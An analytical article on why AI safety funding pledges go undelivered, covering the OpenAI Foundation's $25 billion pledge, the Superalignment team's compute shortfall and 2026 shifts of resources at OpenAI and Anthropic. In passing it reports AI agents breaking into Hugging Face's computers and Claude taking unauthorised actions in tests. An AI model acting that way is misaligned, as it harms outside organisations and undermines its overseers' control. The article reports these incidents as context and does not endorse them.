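# Why pledged AI safety funding goes undelivered

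## What a funding pledge is and how a gap appears

A funding pledge is a public promise to provide money, staff or compute (the processing capacity of specialised chips) for a stated purpose. In AI safety, the field of research and oversight that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, most pledges come from companies, governments and philanthropists. Companies that build AI promise a share of their budgets or of their compute, which safety experiments and commercial products both need. Governments promise public money for institutes and research programmes, and foundations and wealthy individuals promise grants. Some of this support has reached researchers late, some only in part and some not at all, and observers disagree about why.

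Part of the disagreement comes from loose words. An award is a decision to give a named recipient a stated sum. Disbursement is the payment of that sum. Delivery is the point at which the money, chips or people reach those who will use them. The delivery gap at a date t is then

G(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P(t) is what the funder promised to provide by that date and D(t) is what the funder had delivered by then. The subtraction is trivial, but P(t) has a value only if the pledge came with dates, and outsiders can fill in D(t) only if they can see the payments. Large pledges often fail on both counts.

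### From announcement to use

Announcing a pledge does not transfer any money, and the person who announces it often does not control the funds. A minister may announce a pledge before parliament has voted, or a foundation's chair may do so before the board has approved any grants. A pledge without a date can stall at this stage, because nobody inside the organisation has a deadline to meet.

Next, the pledger has to budget the money. In most democracies, a government can spend only what the legislature has appropriated, meaning authorised by law for a purpose, and legislators can cut the sum, delay the vote or redirect the money. At a company, a manager has to take cash or chips from another team. This was the hard part of OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of its compute to safety research. A foundation that holds shares has to sell some of them.

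The funder then needs recipients. Staff usually write a call for proposals, applicants respond, and reviewers assess the proposals. If there are no staff to write the call, or no good applications, the money stays with the funder. Some funders skip the open call and invite organisations they already know, which is faster but lets outsiders see less of the process.

A funder has to decide on each award and usually sign a contract afterward. Reviewers can disagree, lawyers can find a conflict of interest, and a board may meet only a few times a year. Recipients sometimes wait months between learning they were chosen and signing a contract.

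Funders often pay in instalments. If a foundation approves $3 million over three years, the recipient may get $1 million in the first year, so approvals can exceed payments even when a programme is running well. When the first recipient is an intermediary, the money is also paid before it reaches researchers. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, as Observer reported in *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That appears to be the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian managed the fund at first, and one later group of grantees was chosen from more than 100 proposals. The donor could therefore record the $1 million as paid in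 2024, while researchers had to wait for the fund to choose grantees.

A donor-advised fund can make the gap between a pledge and its delivery much longer. The donor pays money into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction, and recommends recipients later. *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an article on the Indonesian news site JawaPos.com, reports that the Musk Foundation put $20 million into one of these funds in 2025. That money may not have reached any working charity yet.

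Spending is the last step, and it can take time because a laboratory that has received its money still has to hire people and wait for hardware. Unspent money in a grantee's account is not a delivery gap, because the funder has already delivered it, but it may make the funder slower to pay the next instalment.

### Delay, shortfall, relabelling and long schedules

People use the word "gap" for at least four situations, and each needs different evidence.

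When a funder has delivered less than it promised by a given date, the gap is a delay if the funder later catches up and a shortfall if it never does. Only the later record shows which it is. Under US tax law, for example, a private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, but it can make up a deficit the following year. One low year therefore does not prove a violation, as the JawaPos article points out about the Musk Foundation.

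Relabelling is harder to spot because the amount delivered, D(t), matches the amount pledged, P(t), on paper. The funder meets the pledge by counting spending that would have happened anyway. This spending lacks additionality, the extent to which the money is new. Testing for additionality requires a baseline of what the funder spent on the same purpose before the pledge and what it would probably have spent without one. For example, a company that pledges $100 million for safety and then counts the salaries of a team it already employed can report the full $100 million as delivered without increasing its safety spending.

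An organisation whose stated charitable mission overlaps with its product line could sincerely count a product launch as delivery of a pledge. OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual return for US nonprofits, describes the nonprofit's grants and then lists achievements of the business it controls. These include early work on Sora, a text-to-video model, and free access to o1-mini, a reasoning model. The return does not include them in the line for grants paid.

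In-kind pledges, promises of goods or services that the giver values in money, carry a similar risk. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support, for operators of critical services, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. OpenAI sets the price of these tools, so discounting them could cost it far less than $1 billion.

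In the remaining case, the funder always intended to pay over a long period. If a donor promises $10 billion over twenty years in equal annual payments and has paid $500 million after the first year, 95% of the pledge is unpaid, but the donor is on schedule and the delivery gap is zero. Critics who divide payments by the headline figure will mistake long pledges for undelivered ones. Funders who never published a schedule can also excuse missing payments by claiming that they always planned to pay slowly.

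### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest pledge in the field comes from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved with oversight conditions, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake then worth about $130 billion. It pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", the foundation's term for work on the risks that more capable AI brings.

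The OpenAI Foundation gave no time frame for its pledge, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), a story carried by WTOP News. The foundation also did not say how it would divide the money between health and resilience.

Its earlier giving was much smaller. The 2024 return lists $2,641,712 in grants for 2023 and $7,610,333 for 2024. At least $1.95 million of the 2024 money went to safety: the $1 million for the fund at Meridian, and $950,000 that Observer describes as a "superalignment" grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It would be unfair to hold these years against the pledge, because they came before it and the nonprofit gave away a large part of what it had. The same return puts its total assets at the end of 2024 at $14.7 million. The earlier grants are still a useful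 baseline for judging whether the pledged money is new, since continuing them at $7.6 million a year under a new name would supply very little of a billion dollars.

In 2025 the total rose to about $41 million across more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of it seems to have come from the People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations. OpenAI promised $50 million for the fund in July 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The foundation opened the fund in September, received nearly 3,000 applications, and awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups in December. If the $41 million includes those awards, as the matching number of recipients suggests, the foundation's other 2025 grants, including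 any for safety research, came to roughly half a million dollars, and probably no more than a million allowing for rounding. Its grants for AI safety may well have fallen in the year of the $25 billion pledge.

The People-First AI Fund is also the clearest case of a promise that the OpenAI Foundation kept. In the spring of 2026 the foundation awarded the remaining $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026, with applications from 15 June (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). On 1 October it named 163 recipients for the full $50 million (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). These were awards, which don't show when each group received its money. Still, anyone can check the pledge, because it had a sum, a year and a public list of grantees. The money pays for things like legal aid, local newsrooms and a searchable jazz archive, not AI safety.

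### The billion within the $25 billion

On 24 March 2026 the foundation's chair gave the large pledge its first number with a date. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, wrote that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year across life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. The sum would include "early investments" toward the $25 billion. The pledges therefore sit inside one another: the second $50 million for community groups is part of the $1 billion, and some unstated portion of the $1 billion is part of the $25 billion. Adding them up would count the same dollars twice. (The company's cyberdefence billion is separate from all of them.)

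Even this deadline is a little vague. Taylor's year ends in March 2027, but Observer understood him to mean "this year", which would be December 2026. Around the start of June, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the foundation's resilience programme, again promised more than $1 billion "over the next year" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Read literally, that could mean the middle of 2027. He said the $25 billion would come "in the years ahead".

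The next figures appeared in early December 2026, when the New York Times reported on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. The summary cites the filing for the value of the foundation's holdings, about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but does not make clear where the eight-month figures come from. A second Chinese summary, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, attributes the eight-month figures to the filing as well.

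That is odd for a return that covers 2025, since the form has no line for grants made in 2026. A return can include later information, though. OpenAI signed its 2024 return in November 2025 and used the foundation's new name on it, and the narrative sections have room for more. A foundation spokesperson may equally have given the newspaper the figures. Either way, they come from the foundation itself, and no public recipient list or bank record confirms them. They are probably roughly right, since the eight months fit a start in late March, when Taylor made his promise.

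Taken at face value, these figures mean the foundation had approved the full $1 billion with about a third of Taylor's year left. The paid share is less certain because "hundreds of millions" could mean anything from $200 million to just under $1 billion, or 20% to nearly 100% of the approved amount. Approvals come to at most 4% of the $25 billion, or 3.8% without the $50 million for community groups, which belongs to neither health nor resilience. Payments come to between 0.8% and 3.8%, or less if some of the money went to programmes outside the pledge.

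### How much went to AI resilience

For AI safety, the part of the $1 billion that goes to resilience matters more than the total, but less information about it is public. Zaremba wrote in June that the OpenAI Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share them publicly soon. By the strict definition, these were not yet awards, let alone payments. On 1 October, his June essay was still the latest item about resilience on the foundation's home page. On 5 November, none of the ten most recent headlines on its news page, which went back at least to mid-August, announced resilience grantees.

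The health programme has been more open. It announced a first $100 million in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes several of the September recipients and what each will do with the money. Together with the $59.5 million that the community fund awarded in 2026, these announcements account for roughly $285 million of the billion.

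So resilience can have received at most about $715 million, and only if the jobs programme and everything else received nothing. The only figure with a named source is the $130 million, or 13% of the total. Zaremba divides resilience into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, but doesn't say how the money is split among them. By model safety he means independent testing of models and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. An equal split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, but the record contains no evidence for an equal split over any other.

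### On track, late or unmeasurable

There is a good case that the foundation is on track with its March promise. It approved the full billion in eight months, starting from a nonprofit that reported one employee in 2024. That is fast for a new grantmaker, since they usually start slowly.

A critic who counts payments instead of approvals can call the same record late. At an even pace, the foundation should have paid out about $667 million after eight months, and "hundreds of millions" may or may not reach that amount. Taylor used the word "invest", which could refer to either payments or approvals.

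The answer for the $25 billion pledge depends on a payment schedule that nobody has published. The table is calculated as if the money were paid in equal instalments from October 2025, about thirteen months before the December figures. It also counts the full $1 billion toward the pledge, which favours the foundation.

| Assumed length of the pledge | Due by early December 2026 | Gap if all approvals count as delivered | Gap if only $200 million counts |
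|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 10 years | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 25 years | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50 years | $0.5 billion | none | $0.3 billion |

The table makes the crude assumption of equal instalments, and every gap in it would be smaller if payments started low and rose over time. But the foundation could defend almost any row, and the law doesn't require a particular one. The 5% payout rule applies to private foundations, and the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. If the rule did apply, and if all $167 billion counted as investment assets, the minimum would be about $8.4 billion a year, more than eight times what the foundation approved in its best eight months.

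The $25 billion pledge is therefore best classed as unmeasurable for now, especially the part for AI safety. Annual filings will be of limited help. They appear almost a year after the period they cover, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned in the Associated Press story that the forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. The foundation could settle most of the question by publishing a schedule, the split between health and resilience, and a list of grants with payment dates.

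Explanations for a real gap differ on what prevents delivery. Commercial pressure acts when a company sets its budget, because every chip or engineer it gives to safety research could be used profitably elsewhere. Public attention can fade, or a government can lose office, between the announcement and the payment. A field may have too few researchers, grantees and grantmakers to turn a large sum into good awards. Vague wording lets pledgers decide afterwards what they promised. If nobody can enforce a pledge or independently audit its delivery, the pledger faces few consequences for breaking it. A sincere donor whose wealth is in shares or other volatile assets may still be unable to pay when the money is due.

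## Commercial pressure on AI companies

Safety researchers at an AI company need the same chips as the engineers who train its next model and run its current models for customers. A product team can show managers its revenue, and a training team can promise revenue next year. A safety team mostly offers knowledge and a lower chance of disaster, which are hard to quantify in a budget. If the commercial explanation is right, the safety team loses out when chips are short, and its losses grow as the company succeeds.

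The strongest version of the commercial pressure explanation does not assume bad faith. An executive can sincerely promise chips when the company has few better uses for them, then find a year later that customers are waiting for every one. The pledge can go undelivered without the executive ever deciding to break it, if something else looks more urgent in each quarterly budget.

### How success raises the cost of a pledge

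The relevant cost is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use that the company gives up. In a hypothetical example, a company owns 10,000 chips and promises 2,000 of them to a safety team. Over the next year, demand for its product grows rapidly. The company buys 20,000 more chips, and the revenue it can earn from each chip triples.

| Invented example | At the time of the pledge | A year later |
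|---|---|---|
| Chips the company owns | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Yearly revenue from one chip in the product | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Revenue given up on the 2,000 pledged chips | $20 million | $60 million |
| The same, as a share of what all the chips could earn | 20% | 6.7% |

The pledge now costs three times as much, although the safety team wants the same number of chips. Suppose the executives value the first 300 chips for safety work at $40,000 each per year, because that is enough to produce some published research and keep the researchers from leaving. They value each further chip at $12,000. When they make the pledge, all 2,000 chips are worth more in safety than in the product, so the promise is sincere and sensible. A year later, only the first 300 are. If the executives follow these values, they deliver 15% of the pledge, and the safety team ends up with 1% of the company's chips.

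If opportunity cost explains the shortfall, companies would deliver part of what they pledged more often than none of it. They would also give safety teams old hardware, because the newest chips earn the most when used for products.

The last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. After its boom, the company can keep the pledge more easily than before, because the pledged chips are a smaller part of what it owns. OpenAI's 2023 promise was of this kind, because it covered a share of the compute the company had secured by then and did not grow with later purchases. Commercial pressure can explain why executives would want to break such a promise, but it doesn't show that they had to.

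Defenders of the explanation can reply that demand may grow faster than the supply of chips, so that every chip moved to safety turns a customer away. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described such a shortage in a spring 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). OpenAI had just shut down video generation. Brockman named two products as the company's top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users, and said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those. If a company will close a consumer product for lack of chips, a research team with no customers is poorly placed to get them. Brockman has a reason to stress demand, since it helps OpenAI raise money for more chips, and he was speaking almost three years after the pledge. Still, he was describing a choice OpenAI had already made, which meant giving up a product.

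Safety researchers also compete with other researchers for compute. *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast episode with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes him as helping to decide which ideas get compute and ranking some 300 internal research projects. A safety proposal can rank below a promising training method even before product teams request the same chips.

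Competition between AI companies adds to the pressure. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how OpenAI set a model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous open questions in mathematics, after seeing online rumours that its rival Anthropic had already solved one. According to the podcast producer SmarterX, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The statement argues, according to The AI Daily Brief, that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. If the signatories are right, the opportunity cost of a chip depends partly on how competitors use theirs, and an executive who gives up a month of training may also lose the company's lead.

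### The Superalignment team

The best-documented broken compute pledge is the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been talking about endowing a prize in the spring of 2023, but then argued for an in-house team instead. A prize, like OpenAI's cash grants for alignment research, would not have taken chips from other teams. *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the main passages of the New Yorker investigation.

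OpenAI announced the team in July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, a problem OpenAI said it had no solution for. In the announcement, OpenAI warned of human extinction and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker estimated that this compute could be worth more than a billion dollars.

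Ten months later the Superalignment team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to these sources, OpenAI never set aside the promised 20%. The team got its compute through the ordinary process, in which management set a budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter, so it had to compete with other teams for chips four times a year.

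Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

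In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

By then OpenAI had gone through a crisis that damaged the team's standing. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Sutskever, as a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and OpenAI rehired Altman within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. According to some reports, he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They believed he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute.

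Five of the sources said that access to chips got worse after the crisis. One disagreed and said the team had faced the same problems from the beginning. If refusals increased just after the team lost Sutskever, its advocate, internal politics may explain some of the shortage. Customer demand could also explain it. Three days before he was fired, Altman announced that OpenAI was pausing new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, because usage had outgrown its capacity. If the team was short of chips from its first quarter, losing Sutskever can't have been the main cause. Both accounts could be true, since he may have got the team a little more than it would otherwise have had, but still far less than OpenAI had promised.

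Leike resigned the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

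Two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it had actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

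It seems nearly certain that the team got far less than the promised amount. Two news organisations reported it two years apart, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI has not published any figures that contradict them. Even if OpenAI owed the team only 5% a year, 1% to 2% would be less than half of that. The exact shortfall is less certain. The four people in the New Yorker may overlap with Kahn's six, and Tech Brew took its 1% to 2% figure from the New Yorker. The percentages may also refer to different totals. For example, if OpenAI's total compute had tripled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one.

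The evidence that products took the chips is weaker. Kahn names the executives who refused the requests, but not the projects that received the chips instead. The researchers' belief about the better hardware is an inference by people who had lost the argument, and OpenAI denies it. The old cluster is consistent with opportunity cost, but a research team working on large new models might have taken priority over the safety team for the newer chips as easily as a product team could. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to release its allocation records for those quarters, including both refused and granted requests.

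### Outbid, or never meant

A harsher account is that nobody outbid the safety team, because OpenAI had never intended to give it the chips. On this account, the pledge helped OpenAI before it handed over any chips, by attracting researchers who worried about AI, keeping others from leaving and making the company look responsible. thezvi covers the story under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake".

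Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI had reasons to want one, because many of its researchers cared about safety and Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, could hire them. OpenAI's mission had also helped it recruit before. Altman told early recruits that the company would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took large pay cuts to join. In a separate episode, executives dropped a plan to have countries compete to fund OpenAI after several employees talked about quitting. One person quoted by the New Yorker thought that Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. thezvi also reads the New Yorker's investigation as showing that Altman used promises of large safety investments in recruiting as early as late 2022.

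None of this proves that the pledge was insincere. Leike was describing its effect, and a promise can keep employees from leaving whether or not it is sincere. A sincere pledge would probably retain them better, for as long as they believed it. Murati's reported reply is stronger evidence of insincerity, because she was one of the executives deciding on the chips. But the remark is known only second-hand, and it doesn't show when she came to that view. She may have known in July 2023 that OpenAI could not spare the chips, or she may have concluded it months later and applied it to the original pledge in hindsight.

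The two accounts imply different records inside OpenAI. If executives meant to keep the pledge, the records should show that someone worked out before the announcement roughly how many chips it would take and which teams would give them up. If the pledge was mainly for recruitment, early messages would discuss how researchers and the press might react, and no one would have budgeted for the 20%. An email from before July 2023 in which an executive called the 20% impossible would nearly settle the question.

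The first two quarterly budgets would also help show whether the pledge was sincere. If the company meant it but other work later took priority, the team's allocation should have started near the promised rate and fallen as demand for chips rose, whereas under a hollow pledge it would have started low. Kahn's dissenting source said the team had trouble from the start, which gives some support to the view that the pledge was hollow. But this is only one source, and demand for AI products was already high in the summer of 2023, so commercial pressure could have cut the first allocation too.

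Another useful comparison would be with OpenAI's other long-term research teams that had no product to sell. If executives refused their requests for chips just as often, the safety team was facing the same shortage as everyone else. If those teams got their chips, the problem was something about safety work or the people doing it.

Altman's view of safety research may be a further explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that when the New Yorker asked him why so many safety researchers had left, he said his "vibes" did not fit with much of traditional AI safety work. He also defended his changing commitments by saying that the field changes very quickly. If he stopped believing in the kind of research the Superalignment team did, he would have seen less value in giving it chips just as the cost of doing so rose. That would fit his May 2024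 statement with Brockman, in which they favored testing over theory. It would also mean that OpenAI might have cut the team even without commercial pressure.

The pledge was probably neither fully sincere nor deliberately deceptive. Executives seem to have chosen an impressive number without working out what it would require. One of Kahn's sources said the team never had clear metrics for calculating the 20%, which supports this reading, as does Murati's reply. Competing demands can easily displace such a pledge because no team has agreed to give anything up for it.

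### What OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

Commercial success alone does not seem to deprive safety work of resources. Any such effect should have been strongest in 2026, when OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* reports, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet both companies said that they had moved large amounts of compute or staff toward safety.

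OpenAI's shift followed the July incident in which its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% compute overhead, and SmarterX specifies that this is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models.

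On 30 September Chen gave MIT Technology Review a broader figure. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training to safety work, in which he included monitoring. Taken literally, that shift alone would be several times what the Superalignment team reportedly had, but the two figures cover different work. If the monitored models used between a quarter and half of OpenAI's compute, a 20% monitoring overhead would come to 5% to 10% of the total and account for Chen's whole figure. Nobody outside the company knows what fraction of its compute those models use, so the amount that went to alignment research could be large or close to nothing.

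News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt*, an Austrian report based on the newspaper Welt am Sonntag, says that OpenAI also took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps.

Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during tests in 2026, and the company reassigned staff in two rounds. In the summer it moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave security work to researchers who normally do pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could go back to their old jobs.

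The second round came at the end of November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He said no incident had prompted it.

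Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Less than two weeks later, it announced the delay. The announcement is good evidence against a crude version of the commercial explanation, because a newly listed company has strong reasons not to tell investors that its next product will be late. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks in launching models "costly delays". A sceptic can answer that Anthropic already had the investors' money, and that a reputation for caution helps it win customers and staff. The sceptic may be right about the motive, but Anthropic would still lose time.

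Opportunity cost is consistent with these shifts if one considers the value of safety work as well as the value of the work it displaces. After the summer's incidents, monitoring and security were worth more to the companies, since another breach could drive away customers, bring in regulators or stop training altogether. Newsroom America, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training. The company could have done this work then, but it seems to have become a priority only once the damage from neglecting it was visible.

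The commercial explanation can't be tested if its defenders can account for any contrary fact by saying that the value of safety must have risen. A testable version has to specify which safety work gets chips and where those chips come from. If commercial pressure drives these decisions, we would expect companies to favour work that protects current products over research on future systems, and to avoid taking chips that serve paying customers.

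OpenAI fits this quite well. Monitoring is the only use Chen specifies for the moved compute, which came from training. Training earns nothing until a model is ready, and the paused runs may have left chips free, which would have made the shift cheaper still. Anthropic fits less well. Much of its effort went into security, but Amodei's list also includes alignment, and some of the people came from the inference teams, which run models for customers.

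OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine the company's business or revenue growth, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* reports. If so, commercial pressure was a poor excuse for refusing a small safety team its chips. But Friar was reassuring investors, and OpenAI can sell existing models for longer only while competitors don't have better ones. Altman was more willing to admit the pressure. According to Mint, he said OpenAI was staying private because a listing could push it to put investors' expectations before safety. Private investors who pay a trillion-dollar price have expectations too, so staying private may not help much.

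Competition limited OpenAI's slowdown. Chen said the company would not take itself far off the frontier, and MIT Technology Review quoted him in its headline: "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". He said the aim was to set an industry norm. That makes sense if rivals follow, because a company loses less by slowing down when its competitors do too.

The desire to retain staff, which critics see as a motive for the 2023 pledge, may also have contributed to the 2026 shifts. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Many employees had signed a public call for a slower pace, which gave executives a commercial reason to show them some action. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that loses them to a rival can't replace them by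 buying more chips. The motive is less troubling here because the companies say they have already moved the resources, rather than promising to do so over four years.

No outsider is known to have checked either company's numbers. The 5% to 10% figure comes from an interview with an OpenAI executive, and the information about reassignments at Anthropic comes from the company's blog and an essay by its chief executive. Neither company gave a baseline, so the share of compute or staff each now devotes to safety is unknown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the first pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left after more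 than three years. Robinson describes the company's approach as reactive, saying it fixes problems only when they emerge.

If Robinson is right, the extra resources could disappear again when the problems seem solved. Anthropic included a provision for reversing its summer reassignments, and its next pre-training run is due to start in January. OpenAI has not said how long it will keep the 5% to 10% on safety work, or what would happen to that share when its largest training runs need the chips.

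## Fading attention and changes of government

Government pledges compete for money with hospitals, pensions and whatever is in the headlines that week, and commercial pressure explains little of why they go unpaid. A minister usually announces money for AI safety when the subject is in the news, but the treasury and the legislature have to find it months or years later. By then, public and political attention may have fallen. Even a sincere minister can find few allies in the next budget round, because paying for a promise that voters have forgotten earns little credit.

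If fading attention causes delivery gaps, we would expect governments to promise the most when attention peaks and fall behind as it declines, even when the same party stays in office. Gaps under the same party are better evidence because a new government may drop its predecessor's promises while the public cares as much as ever. A gap may also arise because the announcement never had money behind it.

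### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how attention fades is *Up and down with ecology*, by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972). He argued that most major domestic problems in the United States go through a five-stage cycle.

In the first stage, a problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than later. Dramatic events then bring on the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", in which the public takes fright and politicians feel pressure to claim that they can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people gradually learn that a solution requires a great deal of money and sacrifices from groups that benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, such as drivers in the case of smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged,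 others avoid a threatening subject or grow bored, and a newer issue enters its own second stage. In the fifth stage, interest stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote about attention rather than budgets, but his stages apply easily to pledges. A government makes its promise in the second stage, and the payments fall due in the third or fourth.

Downs's fifth stage fits this argument poorly, because he wrote that the institutions and programmes created at the peak almost always survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had set up for the War on Poverty in the 1960s. It still existed when he wrote, with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. But President Nixon later began dismantling it, in 1973, and the Reagan administration closed its successor in 1981. Both times, the push came from a president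 who disliked the programme rather than from fading public interest.

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's idea on the US federal government in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of government bodies between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern, then fell, but not to its old level. In five policy areas that showed a clear rise, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Governments also tended to replace the new bodies instead of abolishing them outright. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

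A body that a government founds in a moment of alarm is therefore likely to survive in some form, often under another name and with a changed task. Its survival does not mean that it keeps its money, since an organisation can exist for decades on very little. Peters and Hogwood deliberately did not use budgets, because budgets change for many reasons unrelated to political interest.

Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems with three features. Only a minority suffers from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause them, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI safety probably has the first two features, but the third is doubtful in 2026, after AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations. Further incidents could keep AI safety in the news for longer than smog stayed there.

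### Focusing events

Political scientists, notably John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland, have studied focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. The idea appeals to people who work on AI safety because an accident might release money that years of reports could not.

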